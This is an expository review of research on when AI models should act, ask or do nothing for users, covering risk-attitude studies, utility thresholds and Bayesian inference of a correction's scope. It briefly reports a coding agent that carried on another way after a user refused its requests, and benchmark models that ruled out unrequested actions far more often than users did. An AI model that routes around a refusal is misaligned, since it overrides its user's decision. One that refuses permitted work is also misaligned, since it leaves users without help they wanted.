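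The row for one to four queries gives the best hint about prediction across domains. Four queries can cover at most four of the eight domains, so many of the predictions must have concerned domains missing from the user's history, yet accuracy still rose by nearly 11 points. Most likely, a few decisions were enough to show whether someone was generally permissive. But each query could involve several decisions, one for each piece of data, so a few queries provide more evidence than a single "stop doing that". Wu and colleagues also don't say whether they limited collaborative filtering to the same few queries. If they did not, some of the improvement came from a longer record.

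The system predicted one user's decisions with only 49.0% accuracy, worse than a coin toss. This user was generally willing to share data in smart home, travel and health, but tended to refuse in social life, finance and shopping. Wu and colleagues suspect that when the system had more decisions from the permissive domains, it also predicted permission in the restrictive ones, and that when it had more from the restrictive domains, it also predicted refusal in the permissive ones.

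This user's decisions were consistent within each domain but differed sharply between domains. The standard deviation across domains was 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5. Someone who allows 93% of requests in half the domains and 7% in the other half would have that figure, and repeating their last answer from the same domain would be right about 87% of the time. The system failed because it applied this user's decisions in one domain to another.

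Other people with varied preferences were easier to predict. Of the fifth of users the system predicted worst, 22.2% had a standard deviation of at least 0.27, compared with 13.9% of those it predicted best. People who treat domains differently are hard to predict mainly when the system has not learned how their preferences vary by domain. If Ruth is protective of her writing and cares little about groceries, her assistant could learn both, but only if it records which kind of task each reaction came from.

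### Risk in five domains

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether some people are risk-takers in general or only in certain parts of life. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) made an influential case for the second view in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*. They asked 560 students to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to do 101 risky things across five domains. These included co-signing a friend's car loan (financial), driving after three drinks (health and safety), bungee jumping (recreational), cheating on an exam (ethical), and voicing an unpopular opinion at a social occasion (social).

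The researchers kept the ten most informative activities in each domain and averaged each student's answers about them. The average correlation between domains was 0.44. The researchers then revised the questionnaire, split financial risks into investment and gambling, and gave it to another 357 students. This time the average correlation was 0.26.

Correlations between pairs of domains vary widely around the average. In the revised version, health risks correlated at 0.61 with ethical risks but at only 0.04 with investment. Social risks were almost unrelated to the other domains, and leaving them out raises the average to 0.35. Whether risk-taking carries over from one domain to another therefore depends on which domains we compare, and probably on how the researchers worded the questions.

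A month after the first survey, 121 of the students took it again. The correlation between their first and second scores in the same domain ranged from 0.44 for financial risks to 0.80 for recreational ones, with an average of 0.66. These retest scores let us separate lasting differences between domains from noise, which we could not do for initiative with the car survey. Dividing 0.44 by 0.66 gives a correlation of about 0.67 between students' lasting preferences in two domains. That is high, but it applies to averages over ten activities, and a student's feelings about a single activity, such as bungee jumping, would be much harder to predict.

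To show that attitudes to risk were domain-specific, Weber and colleagues labeled students risk-averse or risk-seeking in a domain if their score was more than one standard deviation from the mean, and neutral otherwise. No student was risk-averse in all five domains, and only four were risk-seeking in all five. This seems like strong evidence against a general tendency.

But the same table contains evidence of a general leaning. Of the 116 students it covers, only two were risk-averse in one domain and risk-seeking in another. The rest were neutral in every domain or leaned in only one direction. If the domains were unrelated, we would expect about 33 students to lean both ways. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the consistency, because the researchers chose these students to cover the full range of total scores. Still, the students had general leanings, which were strong enough to class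 them as risk-averse or risk-seeking only in some domains.

Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, surveyed 359 adults and found that risk-taking varied about seven times as much within people as between them. This ratio can understate how much risk-taking in one domain predicts risk-taking in another, because the variation within people includes differences between domains that everyone shares. In the revised student survey, for example, women averaged 3.71 for social risks and 1.75 for ethical ones. As with the car functions, shared differences like these don't count against transfer.

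Weber and colleagues also tried to explain why the same person takes risks in one domain and avoids them in another. They modeled each person's willingness to do something as:

willingness = *a* × expected benefit + *b* × perceived risk + *c*

The number *b* is negative for someone who avoids whatever looks risky to them. The researchers estimated it separately for every student and domain. In 113 of 116 cases, the student either avoided perceived risk or was indifferent to it in every domain. Students who took more risks mostly saw the activities as safer or more rewarding.

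For Ruth, this would mean she dislikes losses as much in shopping as in writing, but sees a rewritten paragraph as a real loss and a different coffee as a trivial one. Her assistant could then predict her better by learning what she thinks she could lose than by counting her complaints.

The model has weaknesses. Each estimate of *b* used only ten activities, and the size of *b* in one domain did not correlate significantly with its size in another. Nearly everyone consistently disliked risk, which does not help to tell people apart. Students also tended to rate activities as either safe and beneficial or dangerous and useless, and some may have judged an activity safe because they already wanted to do it.

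### A general factor built from weak correlations

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues collected much more data on each person. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were self-ratings, including a version of the questionnaire by Weber and colleagues. Nine came from behavioral tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and most of these tasks offered real money. The other eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

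The measures correlated only weakly with one another. The average correlation was 0.20 between self-ratings, 0.08 between behavioral tasks, and 0.06 between a self-rating and a task. Even so, the researchers used a statistical model to identify a general factor of risk preference, which they call *R*, and seven factors for narrower areas such as health, money and traffic. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which draws on the same data, *R* accounted for 61% of the variation that the factors explained. For 109 people, scores on *R* correlated at 0.85 with their scores six months later.

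Measures with little in common can produce a stable trait because unrelated influences largely cancel out in a total, as they do in an average of one driver's answers. If 22 measures correlate at 0.20 on average, their total would correlate at 0.85 with a total from 22 similar measures, but at only 0.41 with any single new measure.

Risk preference can therefore be a stable trait, as Frey and colleagues argue, and still be a poor guide to a particular decision, as Weber and colleagues argue. The second point matters more for an assistant, because it has to predict particular decisions.

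Later work has made the general factor look weaker. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 risk measures from 579,114 people. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. Self-ratings of willingness to take risks had an average correlation of 0.41 with each other, but the average between measures of different kinds was only about 0.1 or less. Noise in the measures does little to explain this pattern, since differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in the correlations, while whether two measures concerned the same domain explained 11%. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that all these measures capture the same thing.

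Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, tested whether general risk preference is still useful for prediction once more specific information is available. They asked 760 people about 19 risky behaviors and compared many possible predictors. General risk preference predicted the behaviors on its own, but it no longer helped once the analysis included impulsivity, thrill-seeking, and attitudes to health and social risks.

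Impulsive people and thrill-seekers probably also describe themselves as risk-takers, so the specific measures may already contain most of what the general one would add. An assistant that knows nothing else about a new user could therefore still learn something from the answer to a general question, but it should rely on that answer less as it sees how the user reacts to particular tasks.

### Trust in automation and desire for control

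Attitudes to technology may not be a better basis for prediction than attitudes to risk. A user's general propensity to trust automation, which Biswas and colleagues measured before their experiment, affects what the user expects at the start, but not necessarily what they accept after the assistant has acted.

Wu and colleagues asked people how much they trusted AI tools not to violate their privacy. Those with more trust chose "always share" somewhat more often, but trust did not strongly affect permissions overall. The question was also only about privacy, and Ruth may trust her assistant to keep her card number safe but doubt that it can choose coffee.

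Flemings and Annavaram found a similar weakness in stated attitudes across five datasets on privacy and AI. Language models often predicted people's answers less accurately from their attitudes to privacy than from their past experience with AI. This result depends on how well the models can use the information, so it may understate what the attitudes reveal. It is still a reason not to set up an assistant with one question about how much the user trusts AI.

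Desire for control, the wish to make decisions and direct events oneself, seems more relevant when an assistant acts unasked. But direct evidence is lacking, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Asp and colleagues measured it.

Research on risk gives an indirect reason to think that people may be less tolerant of risks an assistant takes for them than of risks they take themselves. Weber and colleagues cite earlier work in which managers distinguished sharply between gambling, where they could not influence the odds, and risks they could manage through skill or information. People see a risk as smaller when they feel in control of it, and an assistant that acts without being asked takes away some of that control.

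A questionnaire on desire for control would face the same difficulty as one on general risk preference. Some people may want to direct everything, but others may insist on controlling their prose and gladly leave the groceries to an assistant. Researchers would need to check whether a general score still improves predictions after the assistant has seen a few of the user's reactions in the relevant domain.

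### Questionnaires, tasks and reactions

Most of these findings can be put on the same scale as the car survey.

| What the researchers compared | Average correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred initiative levels for two car functions | 0.25 | Calculated from Zepf and colleagues |
| Self-rated risk-taking in two domains, first version | 0.44 | Weber and colleagues |
| Self-rated risk-taking in two domains, revised version | 0.26 | Weber and colleagues |
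| Two self-ratings of risk-taking | 0.20 | Frey and colleagues |
| Two self-ratings of risk-taking, many studies | 0.41 | Bagaïni and colleagues |
| Two behavioral tasks | 0.08 | Frey and colleagues |
| Two behavioral tasks, many studies | 0.20 | Bagaïni and colleagues |
| A self-rating and a behavioral task | 0.06 | Frey and colleagues |

The correlations are all positive but well below 1, so people seem to have a modest general tendency, with large differences between domains. The permission study fits this pattern, but it has no row in the table because Wu and colleagues report how much each person varied, not how strongly the domains correlated. Its participants look more consistent than those in the risk studies, but we can't tell whether data-sharing preferences carry over better or only appear to because most people said yes to most requests.

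The literatures differ most on how much the method matters. In the risk studies, people's self-reports hardly predict their behavior in a task with money at stake. Weber and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link when students played a card game for real money. The number of risky choices students made correlated at 0.28 with their self-rated financial risk-taking, and almost as strongly with their ratings for ethical, health and recreational risks. If initiative works like this, a user who asks for a "very proactive" assistant on the first day may object to much of what it does.

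This gap also affects how far we can rely on the permission study. Its participants answered similar questions about an imaginary assistant in a single session of about 18 minutes, which may explain some of their consistency. Wu and colleagues tested whether early answers predict later ones, which is easier than predicting how someone will react after an agent has actually used their passport.

Ruth's complaint about the paragraph is an actual reaction, so it is more relevant than a questionnaire, but it is only one observation. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of behavioral measures at only 0.25, compared with 0.61 for self-ratings of willingness to take risks, even though most of the behavioral measures combined several choices. One complaint could be at least as noisy, so her assistant should adjust quickly once she reacts to something in code or shopping.

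## How stakes change what the same person will accept

A user might let an AI assistant tidy a draft without asking but insist on approving every purchase. Both choices could come from a single preference for wasting as little time as possible, rather than separate preferences for writing and shopping, because a bad purchase takes longer to fix than a bad edit.

### When acting beats asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives the classic account of this choice. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment. The method gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

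A simple version counts everything in minutes lost. Let *p* be the chance that the user wants the action, *c* the loss if they don't, and *a* the cost of being asked. If the assistant acts, the user loses nothing when they want the action and *c* when they don't, which averages (1 − *p*)*c*. If it asks, the user loses *a* either way, but the assistant then does the right thing. Acting therefore beats asking when:

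(1 − *p*)*c* < *a*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *a*/*c*

Suppose answering a question takes Ruth half a minute. If undoing an unwanted edit to a draft takes her one minute, the assistant should edit without asking when *p* is above 1 − 0.5/1, or 0.50. If reversing an unwanted purchase takes an hour, *p* must be above 1 − 0.5/60, or just over 0.99. An assistant that is 90% sure in both cases should edit the draft without asking, because acting would lose Ruth 0.1 minutes on average, but it should ask about the purchase, because acting would lose her six.

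When Ruth hasn't requested an action, the assistant can also do nothing. If the action would save her *b* minutes when she wants it, doing nothing loses her *pb* minutes on average, so asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *a*/*b*. The table assumes that tidying saves two minutes and the purchase saves ten.

| | Tidying a draft | Making a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if Ruth does not want it | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
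| Do nothing | *p* below 0.25 | *p* below 0.05 |
| Ask | *p* from 0.25 to 0.50 | *p* from 0.05 to 0.99 |
| Act | *p* above 0.50 | *p* above 0.99 |

Ruth values a minute equally in both columns, so her preferences are the same. Higher stakes give the assistant a reason to ask more often, but not to stop mentioning possible purchases.

The table also shows why acceptance at low stakes is weak evidence of acceptance at high stakes. Ruth may be content to let the assistant tidy her drafts even if she wants its changes only slightly more than half the time. Suppose the assistant starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely. After *n* acceptances in a row, its estimate is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One acceptance raises the estimate to 0.67, which is enough to tidy the next draft. The assistant would need 119 acceptances in a row, all for similar purchases rather than edits, before buying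 without asking.

The burden of a question also varies. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts a question as more burdensome if it is demanding or poorly justified. Asking a shopper's size can be useful, but asking for a price that is already on the product page wastes their time. Horvitz points out that the threshold for acting falls when a user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is then more disruptive.

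Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply similar reasoning to questions about what the user wants. Their agent asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its final choice by more than the penalty for asking. They tested it on a mix of two guessing games, one worth 1 point for naming an animal and the other worth 10 for diagnosing a disease. With a small penalty per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best agent that stopped asking at a fixed level of confidence. A fixed level can't suit both games because it ignores the stakes. The researchers set the point values, though, whereas an assistant has to estimate how much a mistake would harm its user.

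An action that looks worthwhile on average can also carry a small risk of severe loss. A type of purchase might usually take a few minutes to reverse but occasionally cost Ruth a month's income. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore adds a limit on the probability of a severe loss, which applies even if an action looks worthwhile on average.

### Different stakes within shopping

To separate the effect of stakes from that of domain, researchers need to change the stakes while keeping the task the same. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, did this for clothing purchases and hotel bookings. They started from a case in which everything was favorable and changed details such as the price, the return policy, or the evidence that the product would suit the shopper. Fifteen people judged 270 cases, with four or five judging each case. They imagined being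 a shopper with a given history and chose whether an agent should leave the product alone, ask first, or buy it automatically.

Even in the favorable cases, only 26 of 63 answers allowed an automatic purchase, while 33 required confirmation and four ruled out buying. When the product was an unexplained bargain from a seller with no ratings, 15 of 62 answers allowed an automatic purchase and 24 ruled out buying. People became more cautious even though the bargain cost only 12% of the shopper's spending limit. A low price reduces *c*, but a suspiciously low price also reduces *p*, the chance that the shopper wants the product.

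People agreed most when cases differed in whether the shopper could return the product, and least when they differed in price or in how well the product matched the shopper's taste. An assistant could therefore use roughly the same default for everyone on final sales, but would need to learn from each user how much price matters.

Within shopping, statistical models trained on a person's own answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of about 72%. Models trained on everyone else's answers were only 30 to 68% accurate, depending on the person.

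Transfer between clothes and hotels looked much worse. For the one person who judged every case, a model was right 83 to 91% of the time when trained and tested in the same domain, but only 31 to 32% of the time when trained in one domain and tested in the other, which is about as often as random guessing among three options. Shimizu and colleagues conclude that each domain needs its own data.

That conclusion is sensible for an assistant that copies levels directly, but the test doesn't rule out transfer, because it didn't adjust for the different averages in the two domains. Participants overall allowed automatic booking in 50% of hotel answers but automatic buying in only 25% of clothing answers. A fairer test would adjust for this difference and include more than one person, preferably nobody from the research team, since the one person tested here was a member of it.

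*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) used a similar method for files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. In one pair of cases, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent either moves an image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Across ten language models, making actions irreversible reduced how often a model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough because Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs for these two features also changed something else.

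Three computer science students judged the same cases, and a missing request mattered less to them than to the models. When the user had not asked for the action, the students' votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, while every model's rate fell by at least 78 points. Three students can't represent users in general, but their votes suggest that people may welcome unrequested actions that an assistant would rule out.

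### From costly actions to cheap ones

Ruth may let her assistant act without asking when a mistake would take a long time to fix, yet want it to ask when a mistake would be quick to fix. Under the formula, this can happen when *p* differs between the two actions. Suppose she allows automatic bill payments. A mistake would take an hour to fix, but the assistant is 99.9% sure that she wants each bill paid, so the average loss is 0.06 minutes, far less than the time lost to a question. If the assistant is only 40% sure that she wants a sentence rewritten, and undoing the change takes a minute, the average loss is 0.6 minutes. It should ask about the sentence even though a mistake with the bill would take 60 times as long to fix.

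The inference also fails if Ruth's objection isn't about loss. She may not care who pays the electricity bill but want to write her own reports. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), writers said they kept their sense of control when they could accept, reject or change suggestions, but felt that AI encroached on their ownership when it inserted or overwrote text directly. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) tested AI writing help with 176 people and found that the help reduced their workload and left quality broadly similar, but weakened their sense that the text was their own. A user could therefore object to an edit that saved time and didn't make the text worse.

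To add this to the formula, let *o* be what Ruth loses when the assistant changes her work without approval, even if she likes the result. The expected loss from acting is then *o* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If *o* is greater than *a*, asking is always better, however sure the assistant is that she will like the change, because better predictions reduce only the (1 − *p*)*c* term.

People also differ in which parts of a text they consider theirs. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) found that professional creative writers tended to emphasize style and wording, while non-professionals cared more about having supplied the ideas. Two users could reject the same new paragraph, one because it changed their phrasing and the other because it added an argument they hadn't made.

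### Reasons for refusal

Loss and ownership are only two of the reasons someone might refuse an unrequested action. Each calls for a different response from the assistant.

| Reason | What Ruth might object to | What might make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The substitute coffee is a waste of money | A better guess or a cheaper product |
| Reversibility | The assistant deletes an old file for good | A backup or a way to undo it |
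| Effect on others | A reminder makes Tom feel pressured | Letting her decide whether to send it |
| Privacy | The assistant reads her bank records to plan the groceries | Using less personal information |
| Ownership | A rewritten paragraph no longer sounds like her | Suggesting the change instead |
| Interruption | An alert breaks her concentration | Waiting, or including it in a later summary |

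The assistant should ask Ruth for permission more often if she dislikes losing money or control, but less often if she dislikes being interrupted. If she types "stop doing that" when a permission request appears, she may be refusing the action or complaining about the request.

Several reasons often apply at once. For example, the drivers surveyed by Zepf and colleagues tended to prefer less autonomy for functions with greater safety or social risk. The second and third reasons in the table both apply to an email, because the sender can't take it back and someone else reads it.

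In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks and rated how much they wanted it to ask before acting, from 1 to 5. They gave sending an email to a professor an average of 4.65. They gave checking which version of an assignment to submit an average of 2.40, although the researchers had designed it as the task with the highest stakes. Their average ratings for finding a payment deadline, comparing internships and planning a schedule were between 2.50 and 2.85.

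The difference between the email and the assignment makes sense because OpenClaw sent the email but only identified the assignment file, and students could check its answer before submitting anything. An assistant's step can have low stakes even when the overall task has high stakes. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways, so they can't say whether irreversibility or the involvement of another person mattered more. Students also rated OpenClaw as less successful at the email than at the other tasks, which may have strengthened their wish to approve its actions.

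Some students wanted OpenClaw to check with them before sending an email, even though they had told it to send it. One said they might have wanted to add or remove something after seeing the draft. This is partly a concern about loss, but it also shows that a request for an outcome doesn't always include permission for the last step. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a schedule as a file. They could easily have deleted the file, but one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it, so reporting an action like this may be enough.

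Students disagreed more about the other four tasks than about the email. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.81 for the email and between 1.27 and 1.47 for the rest. This is partly because many email ratings were at the top of the scale, which left less room for variation. Still, an assistant may need to know less about a user to decide to ask before sending an email than to decide whether it may save a file.

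### What software practitioners allow

Coding agents often ask permission to read files, change them or run commands, so their users have practice in deciding what to allow. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more likely to allow an agent to read without changing anything than to allow other requests. Most were also more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled environment (82.2%) or had access to a clearly limited area (81.3%).

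Survey respondents were more cautious about actions that could do damage. 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and another 23.4% would never allow it. More than half (56.1%) would never give it administrator access to the whole computer. Most (67.3%) were also less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task they had given the agent.

Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only access in general, but 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data and 58.9% would never let it have email or other personal information. Loss alone can't explain these answers. Reading a password changes nothing on the computer, but the user can't undo its disclosure to the agent's provider. An assistant that judged requests only by what they change would treat reading the password as harmless.

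The interviews show that a person may decide differently about the same type of action depending on whether it can be undone. One practitioner was wary of deletions and preferred to do them personally, but relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests state whether and how the user can undo the action.

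Because people compared requests in the survey, it shows that the same person treats different requests differently, but not how well their answer about one type of request predicts their answer about another. The participants were volunteers from professional networks and online communities, who may have stronger views on permissions than most users.

Approvals can also overstate how much initiative someone wants, since people sometimes approve actions that overreach. Of those surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee described skipping review with three hours left before a deadline. In terms of the formula, a deadline raises *a*, the burden of being asked, without reducing the harm from a mistake. The assistant might record that this user trusts it with the code when they were only short of time.

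Refusals can be equally unclear. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that it carried on another way. The agent may have respected each refusal but ignored the reason for it. If Ruth denies access to a file of passwords because she is worried about privacy, finding the same password elsewhere is no better. If she only wanted to protect that file from accidental changes, getting the password elsewhere might be fine.

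### Asking only when there is a risk

An agent that asks about everything wastes time and can make users careless, but one that never asks exposes them to serious mistakes. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a compromise with 450 people in the United States. An agent spoke for each person in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Participants first gave real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know.

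The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three levels of autonomy. The agent asked for approval of every message, asked only when a separate model detected sensitive information ("risk-contingent autonomy"), or never asked. They also varied whether the agent could access all of the person's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none.

Compared with people who approved every message, those with the risk-contingent agent rated their privacy concern 0.79 points lower and their trust 0.49 points higher. People whose agent never asked did not differ significantly from those who approved everything. Access to personal information still made people more worried and less trusting, but less so with the risk-contingent agent.

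People also felt more in control when the agent asked only about risky messages, although they made fewer decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and leave them doing the system's work. The formula also supports asking selectively, since users then have to answer a question only when a mistake would be serious.

The risk-contingent agent may also have helped people notice leaks. Of the people who used it, 68% correctly recognized whether the agent had revealed sensitive information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those whose agent never asked. With about 150 people in each group, a six-point gap could easily arise by chance, so this is weak evidence that selective questions help people notice leaks.

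The experiment does not show how one person's preferences change with the stakes, because each participant used only one version of the agent and the researchers did not vary how serious the leaks were. The agent also checked only for privacy risks, so it would have sent a rude message without asking if the message contained nothing private. To ask at the right times, an assistant for Ruth would need information about which risks she cares about.

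### Storing the reason with the level

LookOut's users could set the probabilities at which it should ask or act, or set the utilities and let the program calculate the probabilities. Setting the probabilities directly is simpler but works only while the stakes stay the same. If Ruth's assistant stored a threshold of 0.50 from her drafts and used it for purchases, it would buy things it should have asked about. If it instead stored what she stood to lose, it could calculate a new threshold for each action.

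A saved initiative level has the same weakness as a saved threshold. If the assistant records "suggest only" after Monday's complaint, it should also record why Ruth objected (or its best guess), what was at stake, and whether she could have undone the change.

If Ruth objected because the new paragraph was worse than hers, the assistant might still make changes elsewhere when it is confident they are improvements. If she objected because the words were hers, it should suggest changes to the sentences she writes to Tom rather than make them, even when it is sure they would be improvements. If she was worried about what the report's readers would think, it could edit her private notes more freely. In all three cases, it could still tell her about the fault in the second function.

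The assistant should mark its guess about why Ruth objected as uncertain until it has more evidence. If she later accepts a similar rewrite offered as a suggestion, she probably objected to losing control of her wording. If she rejects it, she may just prefer her own version.

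## What "stop doing that" can cover

Even if the assistant knew why Ruth objected on Monday, it would still have to decide where her objection applies. She might be protecting her wording in one report that her boss has already approved, or in everything she writes.

### The candidate scopes

Ruth's correction has four obvious readings, each of which includes the one before. She may have meant only this edit, so that the assistant should not put its version of the second paragraph back. Or she may have meant this document, all unrequested edits to text, or all unrequested changes anywhere ("everything" for short). All four readings forbid Monday's rewriting, but they differ in what they allow the assistant to do next.

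| What the assistant might do next | This edit | This document | All text edits | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put its version of the paragraph back | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Rewrite the report's third paragraph | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Rephrase Ruth's message to Tom | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Repair the second faulty function | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

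Ruth's scope might not be in this series at all, because scopes can vary along several dimensions.

| Dimension | A narrow reading of the correction | A wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Type of act | Rewriting sentences | Any change to the text, including its layout |
| Object | The second paragraph | Anything Ruth wrote, including code |
| Audience | Reports for clients | Anything, even private notes |
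| Stakes | Text that is about to go out | Early drafts as well |
| Manner | Changing her text without asking | Suggesting changes as well |
| Duration | Until she finishes this report | Permanently |

Even with only two readings per dimension, there are 64 combinations. Many pairs of them overlap without one containing the other. For example, "anything Ruth wrote" and "all text edits" both cover Ruth's prose, but only the first covers her code and only the second covers a paragraph by Tom.

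Manner is easy to overlook because it concerns how the assistant acted. If Ruth only objects to not being asked first, the assistant can keep proposing rewrites. The correction then only lowers its initiative level from "act and report" to "suggest" or "act after approval".

### Weighing the candidates

The assistant can compare the candidate scopes using Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior for each scope, which is the probability it gives that scope before considering the evidence. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that scope were the right one. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probability of each scope.

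How much a correction reveals about its intended scope depends on how it came about. Suppose Ruth objects whenever the assistant does something within the scope she has in mind, and the assistant chose to rewrite the paragraph. Her objection is equally likely under every scope that includes the rewrite, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. If "this document" was three times as probable as "everything" before she complained, it still is afterwards. Only the priors and other evidence can help the assistant choose between them.

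The following numbers are invented, and the example leaves out "this edit" to keep the arithmetic short. The assistant's priors are 0.50 that Ruth meant this document, 0.35 that she meant all text edits and 0.15 that she meant everything. Earlier, it had made five unrequested fixes to the team's code, and Ruth let all of them stand. If she had wanted no unrequested changes at all, each fix would have had a 0.5 chance of standing, because she doesn't always check the code or complain. The chance of all five standing would then have been 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The two narrower scopes don't cover code, so under either of them all five fixes were certain to stand.

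| Scope | Prior | Likelihood of five fixes standing | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This document | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.585 |
| All text edits | 0.35 | 1 | 0.350 | 0.410 |
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The code fixes almost rule out "everything", but they don't show whether Ruth meant only the report or text in general. To tell which, the assistant would need to know how she reacts to edits in her other writing.

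The assistant finds the probability that the correction covers a new case by adding up the posteriors of all the scopes that include that case. Rewriting the report's third paragraph falls within all three scopes, so the probability is 1. Rephrasing the message to Tom falls within two of them, which gives 0.415. For the second function, the probability is only 0.005. The probability therefore falls gradually as cases get less like the original, even if the scope Ruth has in mind has a sharp boundary. What the assistant should do at 0.415 depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

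The priors matter a great deal here. Studies of risk-taking find only modest correlations between domains, which is one reason to start with a low prior for "everything". An assistant can also learn its priors from how earlier corrections turned out. People seem to use past rules in this way when they learn new ones. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss a finding that people inferred an unfamiliar rule's type from a single example of someone breaking it. When the example showed a person causing an outcome on purpose, they concluded that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not letting it happen. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to be of this type because most of the rules they know are, not because of an inborn bias.

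By the same logic, if Ruth's last ten corrections all turned out to be about her own wording, the assistant should expect the eleventh to be about it too. The distinction between causing and allowing also applies to her complaint. The assistant should stop rewording her report, but she probably doesn't expect it to reverse any changes Tom makes.

### A second correction

Suppose the assistant fixes the second function on Tuesday, and Ruth types "stop doing that" again. Of the three scopes in the example, only "everything" covers code, so its probability rises from 0.005 to 1. The assistant would then stop making unrequested changes anywhere, even though Ruth had been content with five earlier fixes.

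Part of the problem is that the example doesn't allow for one-off objections. Ruth may have been changing that function herself, or the repair may have been bad. Suppose that even under the narrower scopes, she would object to one code fix in twenty for reasons like these. Her first objection in code then raises the probability of "everything" only to about 0.07. A second would raise it to 0.42 and a third to 0.88. It takes more than one objection to outweigh the five fixes she accepted.

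The right scope may also be missing from the list. Suppose Ruth wrote the second function, while colleagues had written the code in the five earlier fixes. "Anything Ruth wrote" would then explain both of her corrections and her silence about the other fixes. Even with a prior of only 0.10, below the 0.15 for "everything", this scope would now have a posterior of about 0.96 (again ignoring one-off objections). If it were missing from the list, the assistant would confidently choose a scope that fits the evidence badly, because the other listed scopes fit even worse.

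Robots face the same difficulty when a person's correction doesn't match any preference they have learned. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot carrying coffee across a table where the laptop has moved since training. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop, but the robot's learned preferences can't explain a push at that spot. The robot then calculates what the same push would have looked like near the laptop's old position, and finds that its existing preference for keeping away from the laptop explains it. It learns that this preference also applies in the new place, and doesn't need to add another. Ruth's assistant could make a similar check by looking for what the function and the paragraph have in common.

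Several corrections together can also provide information that none provides alone. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, note that one correction is enough in simple situations but complex tasks often need several. In their experiments, people were better able to convey what they wanted when the robot interpreted their corrections as a sequence than when it treated each correction separately or considered only the final path.

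### Corrections meant as lessons

Users sometimes choose an example to teach the assistant. Ruth might spend ten minutes on the first day showing her new assistant the sort of change she dislikes. An example chosen this way would support a narrower scope than the same example would if she were merely reacting to a change the assistant had made.

Suppose there are 4 possible kinds of unrequested change in this report, 20 in all of Ruth's texts and 100 in all her work. (These numbers are also invented.) If Ruth picks her example at random from whatever she wants to forbid, the probability that she picks the rewritten paragraph is 1/4 if she means this report, 1/20 if she means all text and 1/100 if she means everything. With the original priors and no evidence from code, the posteriors are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.01. The narrowest reading becomes more likely because, if she meant only this report,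 her example had to come from it, whereas if she meant everything, she could have picked a purchase, a message or a code fix.

Psychologists call this the size principle. Smaller hypotheses become more probable when examples come from inside the category that the learner is trying to identify. The effect grows quickly with more examples. If Ruth gave three examples, all from this report, "this document" would have a posterior above 0.99. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that the size principle, which earlier research applied to word learning, can help explain the subtle distinctions people draw between permitted and forbidden acts. In the experiments in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, 480 adults and 120 children saw violations of an unfamiliar rule, drawn from one of two unfamiliar groups. The paper similarly argues that people can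 infer from such evidence, without any tribal bias, that a rule applies to only one group. If every edit Ruth cited came from a client report, the assistant might likewise infer that her rule applies only to client reports.

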